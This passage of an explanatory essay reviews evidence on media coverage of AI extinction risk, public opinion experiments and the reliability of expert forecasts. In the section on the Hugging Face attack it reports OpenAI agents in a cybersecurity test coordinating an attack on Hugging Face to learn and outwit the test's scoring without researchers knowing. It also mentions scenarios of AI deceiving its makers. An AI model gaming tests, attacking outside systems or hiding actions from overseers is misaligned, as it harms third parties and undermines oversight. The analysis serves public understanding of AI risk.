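| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Testing that many will produce some apparent effects by chance, so they used a stricter standard to account for the number of tests. The asterisks mark the results that met it.

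The headlines about existential risk raised fear of catastrophe by only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. People were rating what AI could do rather than what they expected it to do.

In February, the headlines about existential risk also made people rate AI as slightly more capable of immediate harm, whereas distraction would have lowered that rating. Alarming news about a technology may make people think worse of it in general.

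The strongest evidence for the distraction argument came in May, when people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten. That result narrowly missed the stricter standard. When Hoes and Gilardi asked again in June, the difference was slightly in the other direction. The published figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points for the June result, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. The two results are not perfectly comparable, because the May sample was half British and participants rated one statement of each type instead of all of them. But chance could easily explain why the results differ.

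The paper's title makes a firmer claim than its results, in which Hoes and Gilardi report no "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction. Hoes was also more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussing long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

Participants came from Prolific, an opt-in panel, so they were not a random sample of either country. They read five headlines once, which is very different from seeing Coxon's warning every day for weeks. The last experiment took place two years before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

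A more basic problem is that participants can rate every danger nine out of ten, while a donor with $100 has to choose which campaign gets it. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank risks and to sign a petition for responsible AI. Those tasks come closer to a real choice, but they base their case against distraction on the ratings.

The experiments are therefore good evidence that a few frightening headlines do not make people much less concerned about current harms, but weaker evidence about the effects of months of coverage.

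### Grants, laws and newspaper space

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. For example, a voter's concerns could stay the same while a minister spends more time in meetings about superintelligence. The paper also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

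Most of the evidence about institutions compares what they did before and after the warnings of spring 2023. Late that year, someone who works in AI governance and is closer to the side that worries about extinction looked for signs that people working on current harms had lost money or attention, and found that they mostly had not.

In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, up from a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021. The same month it gave $1.1 million over two years to Timnit Gebru's research institute, which had received $1 million over three years in 2021. In November ten American foundations said they would give more than $200 million for work on current harms from AI.

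These grants make it hard to argue that the warnings had cut off funding by then. But the individual grants came from a single foundation, and nobody knows what it would have given without the warnings. ChatGPT had made all kinds of AI problems more prominent, so funding could have risen even if talk of extinction had held it back somewhat.

The same analysis compared Google searches about existential risk with searches for 14 other topics, campaigners and organisations. More searches about existential risk went with fewer searches about copyright and more for the Algorithmic Justice League. Most of the other results were too small to distinguish from zero. The calculation assumes that no unmeasured event affected both kinds of search, which the analyst admitted is unlikely.

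Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the most powerful models. The Bletchley summit days later better fits the argument that existential risk distracts from current harms. Three of its four round tables about risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle current harms. That may be true, but campaigners against those harms still had less of the summit's time.

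Coverage of extinction can't have displaced much other AI news before late 2024, because few articles mentioned it. It could have displaced other stories in September 2026, when reporters spent days on Coxon's resignation. A proper test would compare how many stories about bias, fraud or surveillance the same newsrooms published before, during and after that coverage.

### What a sentence or a talk can do

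Hoes and Gilardi measured beliefs about harm. An earlier study by Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), tested whether framing changes support for AI. In March 2020, the researchers gave 1,936 American adults from a nationally representative panel a short definition of AI. One group also read that AI can improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. A second group read that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both statements, and a control group read only the definition.

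Participants then answered questions about developing, funding and banning AI, and the researchers combined their answers into a score from 0 (strong opposition) to 4 (strong support). The average was 2.59 for people who read the hopeful sentence, 2.41 for those who read the frightening one and 2.50 for the control group. The difference between the first two groups was statistically significant but small. A randomly chosen reader of the hopeful sentence would be more supportive than a randomly chosen reader of the frightening one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the sentences had no effect.

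Neither sentence clearly changed opinion compared with the control group. So the experiment shows that hopeful and frightening frames lead to different opinions, but it doesn't show that the frightening frame reduces support compared with saying nothing.

The researchers also showed some people pictures, including film villains such as a Terminator robot and the logos or products of familiar voice assistants. The pictures made no clear difference by themselves, but they did when combined with the sentences. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the voice assistants with the hopeful sentence, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw the film villains with the frightening one. Illustrating a warning about AI with a killer robot may therefore strengthen its effect, but probably by less than this half-point gap suggests, because the gap is between the two most extreme of 16 combinations.

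One sentence is very weak persuasion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) studied a much stronger attempt, an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, arguing that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Attendees could answer the same anonymous survey before and after the event.

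Of the roughly 180 people there, 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people's answers did not change, but 29 went up and 6 went down.

Estimates changed most among people new to the subject. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who described themselves as experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Newcomers also became considerably more confident in their estimates, although an hour of argument can't have given them a way to check the forecast.

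The audience had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the average member already put the risk at about 50%. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 typically answered 5% to a similar question. But the Harvard audience also had to assume that nobody would do much to restrain the companies, which probably raised their answers.

The study also had no control group of people who answered twice without hearing the talk. Some attendees may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, even anonymously. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if sceptics were more likely to leave early, the audience would look easier to persuade than it was. Soares had an interest in the result too, since he gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study.

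The survey is still reasonable evidence that a long, direct argument can change the minds of newcomers who are willing to listen. It is much weaker evidence of how a headline affects people who come across it while looking for something else.

### People who follow the news

Surveys of people's ordinary news habits lack the control of an experiment but cover longer periods. In most of them, people who see more about AI in the media view AI more favourably.

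*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) resurveyed 1,205 participants in the framing experiment about six months later. Those who followed technology news almost every day had become about 0.3 points more supportive of AI, on the five-point scale, than those who rarely followed it. The comparison adjusted for earlier opinions, education, politics and several other characteristics. Watching science fiction did not by itself predict a change in opinion.

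The most likely explanation is that AI news in 2020 was mostly positive. Brewer and colleagues found that 55% of the coverage during those months presented AI as social progress, while 33% presented it as out of control or disastrous. Regular readers may have absorbed the positive view because they saw it more often. If so, gloomier coverage could make them more negative, but a study from 2020 can't show whether this happened in 2026.

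Brewer and colleagues also asked people what first came to mind when they thought of AI. People who followed technology news were more likely to mention its benefits, and also more likely to mention its dangers. Only 56 of the 1,936 people mentioned AI taking over or ending the world, so before ChatGPT, extinction was among the first thoughts of few people asked about AI.

Two other surveys had similar results. Li and Zheng (2024), in *Social Media Use and Attitudes toward AI*, surveyed 5,110 people twice and found that social media use predicted more positive attitudes to algorithms, facial recognition and driverless cars. Choi, Lee and colleagues surveyed 1,206 American adults and found that those who saw more about AI in the media supported it more, especially if they felt angry about AI or had little hope for it.

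People who read news about AI can support the technology and still want it regulated. *When citizens support AI policies* (Liu, Makady and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 1,252 Americans, found that people who read more AI news discussed AI more and knew more about it, and that those who knew more were more supportive of regulation. This suggests one way coverage could affect politics without making anyone more afraid. But people who already care about AI policy probably read more about it, which would produce the same pattern.

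### What the polls can and cannot separate

Polls that repeat the same question can provide a rough check on the media's influence by showing whether opinion changed before or after a burst of coverage. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*.

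That rise came before Coxon resigned, so his warning can't have caused it. The question is also a poor guide to fear of extinction, because it is about daily life. People who became convinced that AI might kill everyone in ten years could still expect it to help them with everyday tasks until then.

YouGov's question about AI ending humanity is more relevant. Concern on that question rose among liberals but hardly changed among conservatives. Both groups lived through the same open letters, resignations and hacking incidents, so if coverage raised concern, it did not raise it equally in both.

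Liberals and conservatives may see AI differently partly because they read different outlets. *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence* examined 7,840 articles and found that liberal-leaning outlets were more hostile to AI than conservative-leaning ones. But this hostility seems to have been partly about AI magnifying social bias, and the 27-country study found that right-leaning American outlets mentioned existential risk slightly more often. Differences in coverage therefore explain the gap in general attitudes better than the gap on extinction. President Trump's support for rapid AI development is at least as plausible an explanation for the gap on extinction.

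Real incidents make any effect of the media harder to isolate. If a poll had found a jump in fear in August 2026, the cause might have been alarmist reporting, or it might have been accurate reports that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. Coverage would in one sense have caused the fear either way, since most people learned about the attack from the news, but only alarmist reporting would give anyone a reason to blame journalists.

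People's own use of AI also makes the effect of media coverage harder to isolate, because someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a fact can become suspicious of it without reading any news about AI. The Decoder reported that the share of people using AI for research rose from 37% to 51% as the share expecting more harm than good rose by 11 points, though only 21% trusted the results. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 70% of people called themselves knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. Over the latest year, the share who saw more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40%, according to Semafor.

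To separate these causes, researchers could survey the same people every few weeks, record what they read and how they use AI, and compare those who saw a particular story with similar people who missed it. They would need to start before the story broke, which is difficult when it breaks as suddenly as Coxon's thread did.

### Does coverage change trust?

People who follow AI news tend to have more trust in that news and in the people and organisations that build AI. Nah, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Trust in AI Mediates*, surveyed 1,252 Americans and found that those who read more AI news discussed AI more and took part in more civic activities. Trust in AI news and in those behind the technology accounted for part of this link. The survey can't establish whether the reading or the trust came first. Reading might build trust, but people also tend to read sources they already trust.

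The link may also depend on politics. *In AI We Trust* (2025) found that the relationship between Americans' media habits and their trust in those who manage AI differed significantly between liberals and conservatives. As the Rutgers surveys showed, the average can hardly change even when Democrats and Republicans shift substantially in opposite directions.

Journalists may be able to earn some trust by explaining AI. In Trusting News' *AI literacy content builds trust and engagement across audiences*, even people with little trust in news reported more trust in an outlet after seeing one example of such content. Trusting News trains journalists to produce it, so the organization has an interest in the result. People who report more trust in a survey also may not return to the outlet.

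None of these studies tested what happens to trust when an expert gives a probability of disaster, or when the date in a warning passes without a disaster. The closest evidence comes from research on official statistics and weather forecasts.

*The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Some participants read a single figure on a subject such as unemployment or migration. Others also read that the figure was uncertain, either in words or as a numerical range. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly. Most of that fall came when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a range.

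This suggests that AI experts could admit uncertainty without losing much of their audience, and that saying "between 5% and 20%" might reduce trust less than saying "there is some uncertainty about this". But a statistician's range for unemployment comes from a survey of known size, while a range for the probability of extinction comes from somebody's judgement. Readers might react differently if they understood this. If they don't, they might trust the extinction range too much because it looks like the statistician's.

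### When the disaster does not come

Many people worry that exaggerated warnings about AI will make the public ignore a real one, as in the story of the boy who cried wolf. Tornado warnings are useful for studying this effect because about three-quarters of those in the United States are false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed more people in areas that had recently had more false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. That fits the idea that residents had stopped taking shelter, though the study counted casualties and did not observe whether people took shelter.

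Surveys of residents have produced different results. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, questioned 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that the actual false-alarm rate in their county did not predict whether they said they took shelter. Residents generally thought tornado warnings were more reliable than they were. People may not do what they say they do in a tornado, so the casualty figures still deserve some weight.

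*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports a laboratory task in which people decided whether to salt a town's roads after getting a computer's advice about ice. Very high false-alarm rates led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly made little difference. People were more likely to follow the advice, and made better decisions, when the forecast included the probability of freezing temperatures.

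Those participants could learn from experience how accurate the probabilities were, because each forecast soon came true or didn't. Nobody has been able to do this with forecasts of human extinction from AI. A probability may make a warning sound more precise without helping anyone make a better decision.

Tornado warnings also have an area and an expiry time, so everyone can agree on which were false alarms. People can partly check Coxon's warning in the same way, by seeing whether anything has happened by the end of 2030, though a missed deadline could mean that the disaster was only late. They can't do this with a warning that has no date. Acting on a warning can't stop a tornado, but it might prevent an AI disaster, and the successful warning would then look much like a false alarm.

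The tornado research gives AI experts a reason to be careful about predicting dates, because some people may stop listening if several pass without the predicted event. But it does not show how quickly this would happen with AI, or whether people who lost trust in one forecaster would also stop believing others.

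## How much can experts' forecasts tell us about an unprecedented risk?

Expert forecasts are good evidence that many AI researchers take the risk of extinction seriously, but poor evidence of how large that risk is. Nobody can calculate the risk from past cases, so every published estimate is either one person's judgement or an average of many people's. The most widely quoted averages come from AI Impacts, which surveys large numbers of AI researchers, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which recruits smaller groups that include people with a record of accurate predictions.

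### What AI Impacts asked

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has run four surveys of researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. The project's *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

The newest results, which AI Impacts released in September 2026, come from answers researchers gave in December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 researchers and about 10% replied. The median answer to its general question about extinction was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%.

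That question asks for the chance that AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so it covers more than extinction. A researcher could answer 30% because they think people might survive with no say in their own future, without expecting anyone to die. Yet Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that headlines about the 2023 results said researchers saw a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace accepts that such a summary can mislead, and says there is some evidence that literal extinction makes up only a small part of the probability respondents give.

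The answers also depend on the wording. In 2023, AI Impacts asked every respondent the question in the first row of the table below, and then one of the other three, chosen at random.

| Outcome in the 2023 survey | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Advanced AI has "extremely bad" long-run effects, such as extinction | 5% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 10% |
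| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% |

Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances of any kind. Yet the median estimate for loss of control was higher. Different researchers answered the two questions, so they were inconsistent as a group, but no individual contradicted himself. Perhaps naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine.

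Critics also suspect that frightened researchers are more likely to reply, but this probably does not explain the result of AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", AI Impacts paid respondents $50, and about 95% of those who answered a question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. The survey could still be biased in other ways, since 85% of the people invited did not respond. The 2024 survey probably also underrepresents staff at frontier AI companies, who now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used.

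The Forecasting Research Institute's experiment with lightning strikes suggested that people write 5% when they mean a tiny probability. Grace also rejects this idea, arguing that someone who meant one in a million would round to 0% or 1%.

A researcher can see a 10% chance of catastrophe in 50 years and still worry more about deepfakes this year. Karanam, of University College London, describes a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% said they were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence. More named malicious use, misinformation or jobs. Only 4% of those invited replied, and the survey asked an open question, so it does not contradict AI Impacts.

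### What a median hides

Researchers' forecasts vary widely around the median of 10%. In the December 2024 survey, a quarter of researchers put the chance at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more. Hanania goes too far in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* by concluding that the field "can't agree on anything", because 72% of the same researchers wanted more work on AI safety. But when AI Impacts asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 34% slower and 29% the current pace.

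A group of 100 researchers who all answer 10% has the same median as a group in which 49 answer 0%, two answer 10% and 49 answer 90%. A government should treat these groups very differently. In the divided group, about half the experts must be badly wrong, and finding out which half would be worth a lot of money.

Researchers disagree even about what AI can do now. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that Cybernews polled 103 of them in October 2026. In that poll, 26% said that AI capable of recursive self-improvement already existed, while 35% expected it to take between three and 25 years. The sample is too small for the exact figures to be reliable, but a split that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

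Where experts work may explain part of their disagreement. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than researchers at frontier AI companies that this automation would lead to explosive growth. Company researchers may have seen more advanced systems, or they may have absorbed their employers' expectations, and the interviews can't distinguish between these explanations.

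Who is surveyed can affect a median forecast more than the survey's methods do. In a February 2026 survey by the organisers of a summit for leaders and thinkers on existential risk, 59 people due to attend gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Kestin and Soares reported a median of 70% after Nate Soares's talk at Harvard, though that question assumed little restraint on AI companies.

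### A tournament that ended in disagreement

A forecast of extinction depends partly on how governments, armies and competing companies will behave, and machine learning researchers learn little about that from their work. Grace and her colleagues cautioned that experts find it difficult to predict even the technology alone, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*.

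To combine technical knowledge with forecasting skill, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 for specialists in various dangers and superforecasters, people who have predicted events unusually well over short periods (Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*). Participants worked in teams, debated one another and could win money for accuracy. The hope was that their forecasts would converge, but on most of the risks they did not, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*.

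The specialists' median forecast was a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, and the superforecasters' was about 2%. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. About half the experts dropped out of the tournament, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may not have been typical.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people it chose because they disagreed. Eleven were worried about AI and eleven, including nine superforecasters, were sceptical. The institute reported that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The two groups also worked together to find questions about the near future whose answers would change their minds.

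The superforecasters earned their record for accuracy on questions that came due within months or a few years, often with similar past events to consult. Skill at predicting next year's election may not carry over to a technology that nobody has built. The specialists' knowledge of AI doesn't extend to politics, so neither group has shown that it can answer this question.

### The 2026 panel

The institute now runs a regular panel of computer scientists, economists and other experts, alongside superforecasters and members of the public, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes. Its survey of 19 May to 10 June 2026 asked about an AI catastrophe on the same scale as in the tournament. Forecasters had to answer separately for a world in which AI progresses slowly until 2030 and one in which it progresses so rapidly that it matches or surpasses the best humans. These are the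 experts' medians from Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026):

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 10% in the corner matches AI Impacts' latest median, but the two numbers measure different things. The panel's 10% applies only if progress is rapid, and a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion people alive.

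An overall figure also depends on how likely each kind of progress is. In an earlier report, panellists forecast what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world looked most like the rapid scenario. The report's wording made the result, 23%, look like the chance of rapid progress by 2030, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeated it as one. The two can differ, because an expert who was sure that progress would be rapid but expected other panellists to disagree could have answered 60%. The institute corrected its wording after a blogger who writes as titotal pointed out the difference, according to a comment under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

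Experts and superforecasters agreed much more closely about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The public gave 35%. Many forecasters expected that cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure would cause it. So people can be sceptical about the largest catastrophes and still expect AI to do serious harm.

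A Bloomberg article used the panel's work to ask whether AI will kill us all. According to *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek version of the article, the best answer is that nobody knows, and the next best is "probably not", with odds that are still worryingly high. That is a fair reading if "odds" means the panel's judgement.

### Why survival so far settles little

Waiting won't soon show which forecasters are right, even if they disagree tenfold about the yearly risk. Suppose a pessimist puts the risk of extinction at 1% a year and an optimist puts it at 0.1%. If the pessimist is right, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving ten years (0.99^10). If the optimist is right, the chance is about 99% (0.999^10). Surviving ten years therefore multiplies the odds that the pessimist is right by (0.99/0.999)^10, or about 0.91. Someone who first thought the two equally likely to be right would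 still give the pessimist a 48% chance. It would take roughly 250 years of survival to bring the odds to ten to one against the pessimist.

Even this calculation overstates how much we can learn by waiting, because it assumes that the risk is the same every year. Most people who fear extinction from AI expect the danger to come after somebody builds a superintelligence. If they are right, the years without a catastrophe before then are almost no evidence about how large the risk is.

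### Forecasts that can be scored

The usual way to judge forecasters is to check their calibration, the match between their stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 10% chance, about ten should happen. Extinction could happen only once, so nobody can check calibration on it. But the same people also forecast what AI will be able to do, and some of those forecasts can already be checked.

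Experts have often underestimated how quickly AI capabilities would advance. Kestin and Soares mention that AI won the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters predicted in 2021. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of a gold-medal performance by 2025, and AI specialists gave it about 9%. AI systems achieved it in July 2025. One surprise doesn't prove bad calibration, since events with a 9% chance sometimes happen, but in most of the surprises AI has advanced faster than predicted.

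AI Impacts' surveys show a similar drift. In 2016, researchers' combined forecast was an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. The date was 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The group of researchers changed between surveys, but a forecast that moved 12 years closer in one year was probably not very reliable.

The 2024 respondents also estimated that machines could do every occupation by 2098, 56 years later than their date for every task. Occupations are made of tasks, so the two dates should be fairly close. According to Portfolio, the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large. An error of half a century in either date would matter a great deal in a forecast of extinction.

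More precise tests of experts' forecasts are coming. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, gives AI at least an even chance by 2028 of building a payment-processing website from scratch and of writing a song that listeners could not tell from a popular musician's. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. In April 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast this measure. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters.

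The experts' forecast implies that task length doubles about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had found a doubling time of about three months since 2024 for tasks that models complete half the time, so the experts were apparently expecting progress to slow. METR also added a new Anthropic model on 8 May, while people were still answering, so some panellists knew more than others. METR has warned that its tasks are too short to measure the strongest models reliably, which can make even a carefully worded forecast hard to score.

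*AI 2027* erred in the other direction. In early 2026, its writers graded their predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress on the things they could measure had been about 65% as fast as in their scenario. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on track. They deserve credit for publishing a grade that counted against them, although they also chose the grading method. Their record is respectable for a forecast that many readers took for science fiction. But the grade covers only the start of the scenario, and predicting how well AI will write software in 2025 is quite different from predicting that it will deceive its makers and kill everyone.

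How accurately experts forecast capabilities is therefore relevant to only part of the argument for catastrophe. If experts keep underestimating progress, dangerous systems could arrive sooner than they expect, which is a good reason to prepare earlier. It doesn't follow that experts also underestimate the chance that such systems would cause a disaster, and they could even be overestimating it.

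### The Hugging Face attack as a test

People who worry about AI had warned for years that more independent agents would break rules to reach their goals, and in July 2026 some did. About 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report that draws on an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research. They did it mainly to find out how the test was scored and how to outwit it. OpenAI's researchers did not know it was happening. Other AI companies soon disclosed similar incidents.

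The attack is the best real-world support so far for the first step of the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe, in which a system does what its instructions reward instead of what its makers want. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) described it as partly what "AI doomers" had long worried about. Until July, sceptics could say that such behaviour had appeared only in artificial scenarios where no outsider got hurt.

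However, the attack is much weaker evidence for the later steps, in which a system resists correction and humans never regain control. The agents were trying to get a good score, and the inquiry's account of their motives does not include a wish to survive or to take power. The attack is also weak evidence about how often agents misbehave, since that depends on how many other tests ran without trouble.

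The warnings were also too vague to score properly. Most had no date, no probability and no definition of what would count, and a prediction that an AI will at some point disobey someone is very hard to get wrong. The people who made them were right about the kind of failure and deserve more attention as a result, but this is not the same as having a record of calibrated forecasts.

The 2026 panel shows how much a forecast question's exact wording matters. Its median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models, but a more loosely worded question could have included it.

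### Alarms that came to nothing

Warnings about technology can come to nothing for quite different reasons, but many people remember the ones that did and conclude that the latest one will too.

The simplest case is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in stages during 2019 because it feared people would use the model to produce fake news and spam. When the company published the full version that November, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The staged release can't explain the lack of evidence, because two Brown University graduates had built and published their own copy in August. OpenAI overestimated the danger of this model but was more accurate about the type of danger, since people have used later and better models for both spam and disinformation.

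The millennium bug, or Y2K, is much harder to judge. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so engineers warned that computers would read 2000 as 1900 and fail. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Critics of the spending say that countries such as Italy spent far less and also had few problems. Its defenders reply that those countries used a lot of software that American suppliers had already repaired.

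Some of the danger was real. A Y2K fault at a hospital in Sheffield gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong result in a test for Down's syndrome. Engineers could set a computer's clock forward and watch the program fail, so they did not have to rely on anyone's judgement to know that the fault existed, but nobody can run such a test on a superintelligence.

The "grey goo" scenario failed for another reason, which is that the technology never arrived. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described tiny machines that could copy themselves and, if they escaped, consume everything alive. By 2004 he argued that manufacturers would have no need for self-copying machines, and nobody has built anything like them. Grey goo is therefore a poor comparison for AI, whose abilities have tended to arrive earlier than experts expected. It still shows that a coherent story about a future machine can be wrong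 at an early step.

When people take precautions against a predicted disaster and it doesn't happen, it is hard to tell whether they prevented it or it was never coming. The best available check is to look at places where nobody took precautions, as critics of the Y2K repairs did with Italy. That check won't work for extinction, because one careless AI developer could in principle endanger everybody.

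The prospect of regulation also makes the forecasts harder to interpret. A reader who commented on Hanania's article pointed out that some optimists probably expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI, and have already allowed for this in their estimates. Some members of the 2026 panel reasoned this way, predicting that smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a tenth of humanity died. A politician who cited their low estimates as a reason to do nothing would undermine the assumption behind them.

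### What 81 papers took for granted

Surveys collect numbers without much of the reasoning behind them. Bareis and colleagues studied the reasoning in academic work on existential risk from AI. In September 2024 they searched two large databases of scholarly journals and found 233 publications. They removed duplicates and articles that mentioned the risk only in passing, and at least two of the three researchers read each remaining article. They ended up with 81 papers.

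They found that definitions often shifted from ordinary AI to machines with consciousness, feelings or a fear of death, usually without an explanation of how software would acquire them. Many papers also calculated probabilities, and their results differed widely. One argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, while another suggested that the right kind of language-based system could cut the chance of catastrophe to about 0.05%. Several relied on AI Impacts' 2016 survey for the date when machines would match people. Readers can therefore think a journal article has confirmed the survey's forecast when it has only repeated it.

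Bareis and colleagues argue that such numbers have "an aura of perceived objectivity" and give authority to whoever produces them. Their most serious complaint is that almost none of the papers discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment, electricity and politics. The papers mostly treated rising capability as a given. In one exception, the philosopher David Thorstad argued that physical limits and diminishing returns would slow any runaway growth in intelligence.

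The criticism about consciousness is fair for papers that rely on it, but the main argument for catastrophe doesn't need it. A system could pursue a badly chosen goal without feeling anything, as a chess program pursues checkmate. The social conditions that the papers left out could also increase the danger. Competition between companies, for example, could lead developers to take more risks. The review also covers only articles in journals that the two databases index, while much of the debate takes place in books, blogs and reports. The review is better evidence that the academic literature has weak foundations than that the risk is low.

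In AI Impacts' answers to its critics, which were not a reply to this review, Grace argues that policy always rests on guesses about the future, whether or not anyone states them. A minister who decides not to regulate AI has in effect guessed that the danger is small. The estimates of a large number of fairly well-informed people are often better than the minister's unstated guess, and they disprove the claim that nobody who works on AI is worried.

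Grace's defence is a good argument for asking experts what they think, but it doesn't justify treating their answers as measurements. She agrees with her critics about that. She calls the forecasts rough estimates and says the best response to them is often urgent further analysis rather than action based on the exact numbers.

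## How can a reader judge a source on a danger that has not occurred?

A reader can check some of what a source says about a danger that has not occurred, and decide how far to trust the source on those parts. The rest is forecasting, which deserves less confidence however sincere or well qualified the speaker is. Philosophers have long asked how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree. Much of their advice works for AI, but the most useful part mostly does not.

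### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice could have good reason to trust one of two rival experts more than the other without becoming an expert too. He lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the experts by other authorities, including formal credentials
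- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. His example is a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Only people with special knowledge can make that prediction now, but on the day anyone there will be able to see whether it was right. An astronomer who keeps getting eclipses right shows laypeople that she knows something they don't, even if they never learn how she does it.

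Nobody can build up such a record on human extinction, though some forecasters have one on AI's capabilities.

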